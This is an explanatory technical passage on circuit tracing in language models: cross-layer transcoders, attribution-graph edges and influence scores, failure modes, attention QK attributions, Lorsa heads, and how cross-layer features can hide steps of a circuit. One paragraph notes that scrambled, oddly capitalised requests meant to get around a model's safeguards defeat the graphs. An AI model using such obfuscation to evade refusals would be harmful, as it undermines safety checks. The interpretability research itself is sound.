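Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are hyperparameters. The tanh is zero for an inactive feature and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The penalty includes the size of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to match.

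The team trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Training a CLT takes a lot of computation, but the same CLT can be used for any number of prompts. The team estimates that training takes about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, for 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

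### Fitting the substitute to one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. With the largest CLT, the 18-layer model's replacement predicts the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts are harder than average because they include only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Still, the replacement model is too inaccurate to stand in for the original on an arbitrary prompt. Its errors also compound, since a slightly wrong output in layer 5 becomes part of the input to layer 6.

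To explain one prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and save the attention weights and normalisation denominators, which the local model uses as constants. They also save the error vector $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ at every layer and position and add it back to the reconstruction. All of the local model's activations and logits then match the original's exactly.

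The local model matches the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. A CLT with no features would also match, because the error vectors would carry the whole output of every MLP. The important quantity is how much of the computation runs through features rather than errors. The team compares the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Likewise, the local model may respond differently from the original when an experimenter changes something inside both, and only intervention experiments can measure this difference.

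### Computing the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error vectors, and the likeliest next tokens. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, include the ten likeliest tokens, or fewer if those already make up 95% of the probability. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

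$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left( W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell} \right)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t} \, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the two layers and $c_s$ and $c_t$ the two token positions. The virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how much the target's pre-activation, its value before JumpReLU, changes per unit of the source's activation. It combines the source's decoder vectors, the target's encoder vector, and a Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$, which describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position carries over to the target's.

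The triangle in $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ stands for stop-gradient. The backward pass that computes this Jacobian treats MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants. Only linear routes remain, and the Jacobian is the sum over all of them. At each layer, a route either continues along the residual stream at the same position or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrices and its attention weight. Because the attention weights are held constant, the graph shows what information a head moved between positions but not why it attended to those positions.

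Suppose a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 4. One head carries its output to the last position with an attention weight of 0.5. The head's OV matrices transform the feature's decoder vector, and the result has a dot product of 0.6 with the target's encoder vector. The virtual weight is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, and the edge weight is $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$.

A feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. By definition, it is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream at its position. In the local replacement model, that residual stream is a sum of token embeddings, decoder vectors multiplied by their activations, and error vectors, each carried forward by a fixed linear map. Taking the dot product term by term gives one number per source, and that number is the edge:

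$$h_t = W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \cdot x_{c_t}^{\ell_t} = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The sum must include error nodes, or it will omit the contribution of whatever the CLT does not reconstruct. If the encoder has a bias term, as in many transcoders, the bias adds a constant that is not attributed to any source.

The edges sum exactly to the target's pre-activation, but removing a source can change the target's activation by a different amount than the source's edge. If the edge from "Digital" is 1.2, the target's other edges add up to 0.8, and its threshold is 1.5, then its pre-activation is 2.0 and the feature is active. Without "Digital", the pre-activation is 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation drops from 2.0 to 0.

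Like edge attribution patching, the formula multiplies an activation by a gradient. Here the gradient is exact, because the method has already frozen or replaced everything nonlinear between the two features. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features, which grows with the length of the prompt. For long prompts, the team starts from the output and computes edges only for the most influential nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, uses a similar approach because a single target feature in a 1,024-token image can require around 10,000 backward passes. Its error nodes absorb the features it finds but doesn't trace further, so the sums still hold. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, instead reduce the number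 of nodes by training features on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. This gives a compact graph but discards token-level detail.

### Influence, scores and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones matter, the team measures each node's influence on the output through all possible paths. It takes the absolute value of every edge and divides each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1. Let $A$ now be the matrix of these normalised values, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the values along it. $A^2$ contains the summed strengths of all two-edge paths, $A^3$ those of three-edge paths, and so on, so the total influence is

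$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In a small example graph with one token, two features and one possible output, the output's logit receives 0.6 from feature F2, 0.3 from feature F1 and 0.1 from an error node. F2 receives 0.8 from F1 and 0.2 from another error node. F1 receives 1.0 from the token. Edges never lead back to an earlier node, so the series ends after three steps.

| Source | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Influence on the logit |
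|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.60 | – | – | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | – | 0.78 |
| Token | – | 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Error node feeding the logit | 0.10 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Error node feeding F2 | – | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | – | 0.12 |

The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at tokens rather than at error nodes. Here it is $0.78 / (0.78 + 0.10 + 0.12) = 0.78$. The score equals F1's influence because the token acts only through F1, and F1 has no other input.

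The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. For every node that has inputs, it takes the fraction that comes from features or tokens, and then averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The logit itself has a weight of 1:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.78 \times 1.0}{1 + 0.6 + 0.78} = \frac{2.16}{2.38} \approx 0.91$$

Completeness partly counts a node whose inputs are mostly known, while the replacement score counts only influence that the graph traces back to the prompt. The two scores can differ widely. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the largest CLT scores 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement.

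Neither score measures how well the replacement model reproduces the original's output. A joint review from August 2025 by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues at several laboratories reports an experiment on GPT-2 in which additional training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell slightly. The divergence between the predictions dropped from 0.33 to 0.20, and the score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705.

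The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by the same influence values and keeps the most influential ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised value by the influence of its target node, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. The team chose both thresholds by hand. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

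Researchers count removed nodes as errors when they compute the scores for a pruned graph. If we removed F2 from the small graph, the logit would receive 0.7 from errors, and both F1's influence and the replacement score would drop to 0.3. F2 received most of its input from F1, but the pruned graph would not show that. *Circuit Tracing* gives the following results for a prompt that ends in an unfinished acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA".

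| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default graph has 55 nodes to interpret. Weighted by influence, 30% of the inputs to these nodes come from error nodes or from nodes that pruning removed.

### Grouping, labelling and reading

The team demonstrates the method on a similar prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym.

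To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes, and the features it connects to. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and features in late layers often promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Three of the features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The team merges them into one "supernode" because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

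In the grouped graph, the features closest to the output promote "DAG" as a whole. They receive input from features that promote a single letter in a particular place, such as D at the start or A in second position. Each letter's features receive input from the features for the matching word ("Digital", "Analytics" or "Group"). Attention heads carry the signal from each word to the last position, where later MLPs amplify it. "Analytics" acts mostly through a chain of intermediate features from layer 13 onward, some of which promote "DA" as a pair. Features representing that the current position is inside an acronym, or that the acronym began with N, also have positive edges to the output.

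"National" has hardly any influence in the graph, even though the model must account for the N already being in place. The team hypothesizes that "National" mostly affects which tokens attention heads attend to, which the graph leaves out. Experiments support the rest of the account, because suppressing the features for a word also suppresses the features for its initial.

The grouped diagram contains much less than the full graph. It omits features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as "this is a math problem" on an arithmetic prompt, and the team deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour such diagrams explain. Grouping also depends on judgement, because none of the automatic clustering methods the team tried worked for every case.

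Labels can also be wrong. In a study of two-digit addition, researchers could check every feature against all 10,000 possible sums, and they found that they had mislabelled some features when they had only example texts to go by. For instance, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check a feature labelled "harmful request" as exhaustively.

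### Where the construction fails

**Error nodes** have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. *Circuit Tracing* gives an example in which a user asks for a macro that searches a computer for passwords, and the model refuses. The request has scrambled spelling and random capital letters. The graph shows refusal features active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it doesn't show what in the request triggered the refusal. The CLT was trained on ordinary text and reconstructs such unusual input poorly. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often deliberately unusual, so the method may be weakest on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to explain. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many other cases error nodes are also so common that they hide the important circuits.

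**Inactive features** are missing from the graph. When $a_s = 0$, every outgoing edge $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is zero, and by default the graph includes only active features as targets. But suppressing a feature can be the decisive step. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features stay off, which a graph of active features doesn't show.

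Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they already suspect it matters. The team found its candidates by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and keeping the features that were active in either. This works when there is an obvious contrasting prompt, but it gives up one of the method's main advantages, that researchers don't need a hypothesis in advance. The team also suggests searching for features that a single ablation would switch on. Lindsey and colleagues still list identifying important suppressive edges as an open problem.

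The influence calculation takes absolute values, so it loses the **signs** of the edges. Suppose that in the small graph the original edges into the logit are +6 from F2, −3 from F1 and +1 from the error node. The normalised values are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so F1 still has an influence of 0.78. If we divide F2's contribution among its inputs in proportion, F1 adds $0.8 \times 6 = 4.8$ through F2 and subtracts 3 directly, for a net effect of +1.8. If the edge from F2 were −6 instead, F1 would lower the logit by 7.8 in total, but its influence would still be 0.78.

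The ranking, the pruning and both scores ignore signs, so a node with high influence may support the answer or suppress it. The edges themselves keep their signs. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, basketball features have negative edges to "football". *Circuit Tracing* mentions setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but an inhibitory feature could then drop out of the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which groups nodes automatically, defines influence as signed but still ranks features by its absolute value.

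### Open tools and vision-language models

Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library in May 2025, and the website Neuronpedia lets people generate graphs in a browser. By August, users had generated more than 7,000. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and again found "Texas" features between the city and the answer. Their paper covers models of up to 14 billion parameters. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion. Neuronpedia (2026) has added graphs that also trace attention.

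Each graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare graphs to "execution traces", records of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find the general procedure, researchers must compare many graphs, which they mostly do by hand.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, February 2026) extended the method to the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which accepts images as well as text. A vision encoder divides the image into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 image tokens, which the language model processes along with the words of the prompt. Yang and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLPs, using plain text, captioned images and questions about images. Image tokens can attend to one another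 in both directions, so an edge can run from a later image position to an earlier one, unlike in a text-only graph.

Labelling is harder for images than for text. If a feature is active on the word "Dallas", the word hints at what the feature means, but a reader can't tell what image token 137 represents. Yang and colleagues used attention rollout in the vision encoder to estimate which part of the picture each token represents, but the maps sometimes missed the relevant region. Collecting examples for about 1,000 features took 20 hours on one H100, while computing the graph took 20 minutes. For a picture of a sea otter, running the model on 30 more sea otter photographs made the features much easier to interpret.

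Features that combine visual and semantic information appear only from around layer 20. For a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", the graph contains features associated with space shuttles, although neither the picture nor the text includes one. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the output changed to Earth. They ran these experiments on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and judged the results by inspection. The experiments therefore show that the features control the replacement model, but they are weaker evidence about the original.

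Yang and colleagues also traced a well-known mistake, in which the model answers five when shown a hand with six fingers. General "hand" features strongly activate the features for "five", while the visual features for "6" are no more active than those for unrelated numbers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder overemphasises the general concept of a hand and that the language model then amplifies it. The graph can support only the part of this explanation about the language model, because it starts at the 256 image tokens, after the encoder has finished. It can't show whether the encoder had already lost the information about the sixth finger.

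## Explaining why attention looks where it does

Attribution graphs hold attention weights constant, so they don't show why a head attended to one position rather than another. For some prompts that choice is the main part of the computation, and the graph then explains very little.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) returns to two prompts on which Anthropic's first graphs had failed in this way. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers call this induction, where the model continues a repeated phrase the way it continued earlier. The original graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the word "Sally" directly to the output "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model copied that word rather than another in the prompt, such as "visiting"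 or "sad".

The other prompt is a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the original graph, "B" features on the letter in the list lead to the output "B", either directly or through features that promote "B". A model that always picked the second option could produce the same graph.

The original edges also sum the contributions of all heads, so they don't show which heads did the copying. Kamath and colleagues therefore had to explain why each head attends where it does and identify the heads responsible for each edge.

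### Expanding the attention score

Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Each vector is a linear function of the residual stream at its own position, so if we write both streams as sums of features, we can multiply out the product. For query position $q$ and key position $k$,

$$S_{q,k} = \frac{(W_Q h_q) \cdot (W_K h_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i \, a_j \, \frac{(W_Q v_i) \cdot (W_K v_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + R_{q,k}$$

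Here $i$ indexes the features active at the query position, $j$ indexes those active at the key position, $a$ is a feature's activation, and $v$ is its direction. The remainder $R_{q,k}$ contains every term that involves a constant bias or a reconstruction error on at least one side. The terms add up to the score, and Kamath and colleagues call them QK attributions.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion and separates the fraction from the activations. The fraction measures how strongly query feature $i$ makes the head attend to key feature $j$. It depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every prompt, and the activations scale it up or down on each one.

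A variant of the first prompt shows why the pairs matter. If the aunt's name is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two strong interactions between the final "Mary" and the earlier "Sue", while the cross terms contributed little. The values below are invented to show the pattern.

| Query feature | Key feature: "token after 'Mary'" | Key feature: "name of aunt or uncle" |
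|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The score from these features is 3.7, and nearly all of it comes from two separate matches. A single test could not produce this table, because it would make the rows multiples of each other. The real table has more entries. One of them, between the query-side bias and general name features, suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query.

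With 100 active features at each position, the expansion has 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest. The expansion also needs adjusting for many current models. If a model normalises the stream before computing queries and keys, researchers have to approximate the normalisation with a linear function. Rotary position embeddings, which are common, change the query and key according to position, so the score depends on information that is not in any feature.

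The method also inherits the errors of its feature dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes a way to find interacting query and key features without a trained dictionary.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attributions explain one head at one pair of positions, so researchers need to know which heads to look at. Transcoder graphs, including those built with cross-layer transcoders, make this hard to determine because their edges can span many layers. With 12 heads per layer plus the residual stream, a signal that crosses ten layers has $13^{10}$ possible routes, or about 138 billion, without counting the positions it could pass through. A backward pass gives the sum over all these routes but doesn't separate them.

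Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing features at every layer. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in sequence, and a longer route becomes a chain of edges with a feature at each step. Each edge is the sum of a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP, and a part that stays in the residual stream. For a source feature $s$ at position $c_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $c_t$, the attention part is

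$$\sum_{n} a_s \, a_t \left( v_t^\top W_O^{n} W_V^{n} v_s \right) A^{n}_{c_t, c_s}$$

where $n$ runs over the heads in the layer and $A^{n}_{c_t,c_s}$ is head $n$'s attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Each term is a head loading, the amount that one head contributes to the edge.

A head with a high attention weight can still have a low loading. Suppose $a_s = 4$ and $a_t = 2$. A head with an attention weight of 0.5 whose output matches the target feature with a strength of 0.3 (the value in brackets) has a loading of $4 \times 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 1.2$. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a match of only 0.01 has a loading of about 0.07. The second head's loading is lower, even though it attends more strongly to the source, because its output barely matches the target feature.

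The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear. The features now sit before and after a whole layer, so these edges run through the original MLP instead of a transcoder. Kamath and colleagues use gradients for these edges, but gradients may not accurately predict what happens if a feature is removed.

They also tried two designs that keep the transcoders. One adds sparse autoencoders to the output of every attention layer, and the other replaces attention layers with a transcoder-like substitute. In both, errors accumulated in the residual stream across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

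### What the repaired graphs show

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new graph separates two steps. In the first, a group of heads at "Sally" attends to the preceding "Aunt". The QK attributions for these heads mostly pair "first name" features on "Sally" with features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The heads copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", which then represents the name of an aunt.

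In the second step, a small set of heads attends from the later "Aunt" back to "Sally" and turns "Sally" features into features that promote "Sally" as the next word. Their attention scores combine a general preference for names with a specific one for names of aunts and uncles.

To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues selected heads with high loadings between the two positions. They scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the computation of those heads' attention scores, so what the heads would copy from "Sally" stayed the same. Removing the features stopped induction completely, and the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead. This is good evidence that the features matter because they affect where the heads attend.

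However, the experiment required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers compensate by starting to attend to it. When they changed some heads and froze the attention patterns of all the others, they needed to change fewer than half as many for the same effect. This fits their explanation, because frozen heads can't redirect their attention, but they did not investigate it further. They also left out the role of word order. If a prompt mentioned several aunts, the model would need some way to choose between them.

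For the World War II question, the important features represent "correct answer" and are active on the tokens of option B. The heads that carry the edges to "B" generally attend to correct answers in any context, because the query-side bias interacts with these features. This tendency is stronger when features at the final position indicate that the model must answer a multiple-choice question.

Kamath and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B, alone or while adding them to option A or option C. They changed the features only on the key side, and report that the experiments validated the mechanism. The graph therefore explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but shows much less about how it identifies 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features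 for the question, but error nodes hide the inputs coming from other positions.

A third case shows why knowing which heads are involved can matter as much as knowing the features. The model answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow, and "No" when the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the stated one. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed a feature that leads to the answer, which is "plausible properties of things" for yellow and "discordant statements" for red. The features on "banana" differ somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the different results.

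The head loadings do explain it, because different heads carry the edges in the two cases. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention scores of one set, the "concordance heads", and lowers those of the other set, the "discordance heads". The interaction between "red" and "banana" has the opposite effect. When Kamath and colleagues weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. The same heads also distinguish $18 + 5 = 23$ from $18 + 6 = 23$, so their role isn't limited to colours, though the range of facts they can check is unknown.

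### Work spread across heads

Head loadings divide an edge among heads, but a head may not be a natural unit of computation. One head can do several unrelated jobs, and several heads can share a job. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features in neurons. If two heads each do half of a job, neither head's QK attributions explain all of it, and each head's attributions also include terms from its other jobs.

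Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, replaces a whole attention layer with thousands of much simpler heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train these heads to reproduce the original layer's output from its input, much as a transcoder does for an MLP. Each Lorsa head reads a single direction and writes a single direction. At position $q$, head $n$ has the activation $z_q^n$, and the layer's output is a sum over the $K$ most active heads:

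$$z_q^n = \sum_{k \le q} A_{q,k}^n \left( w_v^n \cdot h_k \right), \qquad \hat{o}_q = \sum_{n \in \text{top } K} z_q^n \, w_o^n$$

In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the original 32 attention heads, and 128 of them are active per token. In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the original 12, and 64 are active per token.

Because each head's activation is a single number, researchers can trace it back to earlier positions. For the prompt "36+62=", three heads in Llama bring information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number all three respond to.

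He et al. also estimated how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each Lorsa head. About half of the Lorsa heads derive mainly from one original head, a quarter combine two, and the rest combine three or more. However, the paper's main text puts the share that combines several heads at only about 25%. One Lorsa head that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on two original heads, so inspecting only one of them would give an incomplete account.

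Lorsa does not fully reproduce the attention output. In a comparison of training set-ups, it left 11.2% to 11.3% of the variance unexplained, or 12.4% if it had to keep the original query and key matrices. These figures do not show how well a model would work with Lorsa in every layer. Most Lorsa heads never become active.

A more basic limitation concerns why a head attends where it does. He et al. simplified what the heads read and write, but performance dropped sharply when they tried to do the same to the queries and keys. Lorsa heads therefore share query and key matrices in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, and all the heads in a group have the same attention pattern. Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that feed another Lorsa head's queries or keys failed, although induction depends on this kind of connection.

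OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. It introduced them in February 2026, according to *Llamascopium*, the project page for its software. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia can generate attribution graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B, and give the Dallas prompt as an example. Attention units appear as nodes beside the MLP features, and each one lists the features and feature pairs that contribute most to its attention score. Replacing attention as well as MLPs adds another source of error, and Kamath and colleagues chose a different design because of accumulated error.

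Another option is to train the model further so that its attention becomes sparse, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does with GPT-2. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features then takes, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key position pairs. In one example, five heads do the work of more than forty in the original. The explanation is simpler, but it applies to the retrained model, and the original may still spread the same work across many heads.

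### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain a single score, but the head's output depends on the weights that the softmax computes from all the scores. If a head's scores for options A, B and C in the World War II question are 1, 3 and 1, B gets a weight of 0.79. If C's score rises to 4, B's weight falls to 0.26, although B's score and its QK attributions are unchanged. So to explain why the head attended to B, we also need to explain why it didn't attend to C.

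The largest terms in a score can also be irrelevant. A pair of features that adds 5 to the score at every position may be the largest term everywhere, but it has no effect on the weights because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Comparing the attributions at two positions removes such terms, but the researcher has to choose which position to compare against.

Kamath and colleagues compute attributions, including negative ones, at all positions, so they have the information needed to find inhibitory effects. They do not yet have an automatic way to pick out the important ones and have to look for them by hand. An earlier method, in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), followed only the positive contributions to attention scores, although the paper notes that a few strongly negative ones help determine when a head does not attend to a token.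 Lorsa doesn't remove the problem, since its heads also compute their attention weights from queries and keys.

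## How the choice of units changes the graph

Researchers can build an attribution graph for the same prompt from the model's neurons, the features of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), or the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A PLT is an ordinary transcoder, whose features write only to the output of the MLP it imitates. The model's computation is the same in each case, but the graphs can differ in how many steps they contain and in what they suggest the model is doing.

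### Shorter paths with cross-layer features

*Circuit Tracing* compares graphs by average path length, the average number of edges between the prompt's tokens and the output, weighted by each path's influence. In the earlier example graph, the token's influence on the logit is 0.30 through two edges and 0.48 through three, so the average path length is $(0.30 \times 2 + 0.48 \times 3) / 0.78 \approx 2.6$. For a real prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average was 3.7 with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. Both had 10 million features.

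One reason for the difference is amplification, where similar features activate one another in successive layers. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, each per-layer dictionary may relearn a feature that persists across layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. A CLT feature can write directly to all later layers, so the CLT graph needs only the layer-1 Copenhagen features.

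Collapsing a chain saves the reader from interpreting the same feature seven times. It also makes one missing feature less likely to break the path back to the prompt. On the "telephone" prompt discussed earlier, the replacement score is 0.61 with the CLT but only 0.37 with PLTs, although the completeness scores are nearly equal at 0.80 and 0.78. Errors therefore supply about a fifth of the input to a typical node in both graphs, but the loss compounds over more steps on a longer path. With the CLT, keeping 0.80 per step over 2.3 steps leaves 0.60, while with PLTs, keeping 0.78 per step over 3.7 steps leaves 0.40. This calculation is rough and uses path lengths from a different prompt, but it suggests that much of the CLT's advantage on this score comes from having fewer steps.

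CLTs have many parameters because every feature needs a decoder vector for its own layer and each later one. A 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices for a CLT and 12 for a set of PLTs. In the joint review by several laboratories mentioned earlier, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues report that CLTs generally outperformed PLTs with the same number of parameters on GPT-2, though not dramatically. They also report on the skip PLT, which needs fewer decoders than a CLT and adds a direct linear connection from the transcoder's input to its output. This connection reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 but did not improve replacement scores, possibly because it also passes on errors from earlier layers.

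The fine-tuning experiment described earlier, which improved a replacement model's predictions but slightly lowered its replacement score, used one of these skip PLTs. Training it to match both the original model's predictions and its MLP outputs left the unexplained variance almost unchanged. The review recommends training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

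The CLT's advantage doesn't appear everywhere. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared both types of transcoder in an image model, ViT-B/32, and found very similar accuracy when either type replaced the MLPs. Both did worse when they replaced every layer for all tokens.

### A shortcut that hides a step

A CLT can also collapse steps that are not repetitions. In the Copenhagen example, the PLT graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. If the model works this way, the CLT graph shows the wrong mechanism.

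Nobody knows the true circuit in that case, so researchers built a small network whose workings they did know. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. There are two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \operatorname{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \operatorname{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \operatorname{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \operatorname{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

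ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$, and if $a = b$, both $e$ and $f$ are 0. The sum $e + f + g + h$ therefore counts how many of the two XORs are true. One neuron in the second layer checks whether both are:

$$i = \operatorname{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained PLTs and a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, and the PLTs recovered the two steps. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features.

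A simplified, hand-made CLT shows how this is possible. One of its first-layer features has the activation $\operatorname{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, which equals 1 when $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. When active, the feature writes $e = 1$ and $g = 1$ to the first layer's output and $i = 1$ to the second layer's. Three similar features handle the other inputs for which the answer is true, and eight more handle those with exactly one true XOR. The remaining four inputs need no feature because all five outputs are zero. The 12 features form a lookup table that is correct for every input.

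The trained CLT learned a somewhat different table with eight features. Four detect the input combinations for which the answer is true, and the other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs. The CLT's graph connects the inputs directly to $i$ and has no path through $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$, although the network computes $i$ from those four values alone. Cutting the connection between the network's layers would stop it from computing $i$, but nothing in the graph indicates this.

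### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

If the features copied the network's own neurons, an average of 1.25 would be active per input, 1 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The hand-made lookup table never has more than one active feature and averages 0.75. Training rewards accurate outputs and few active features, so it does not favor the true circuit.

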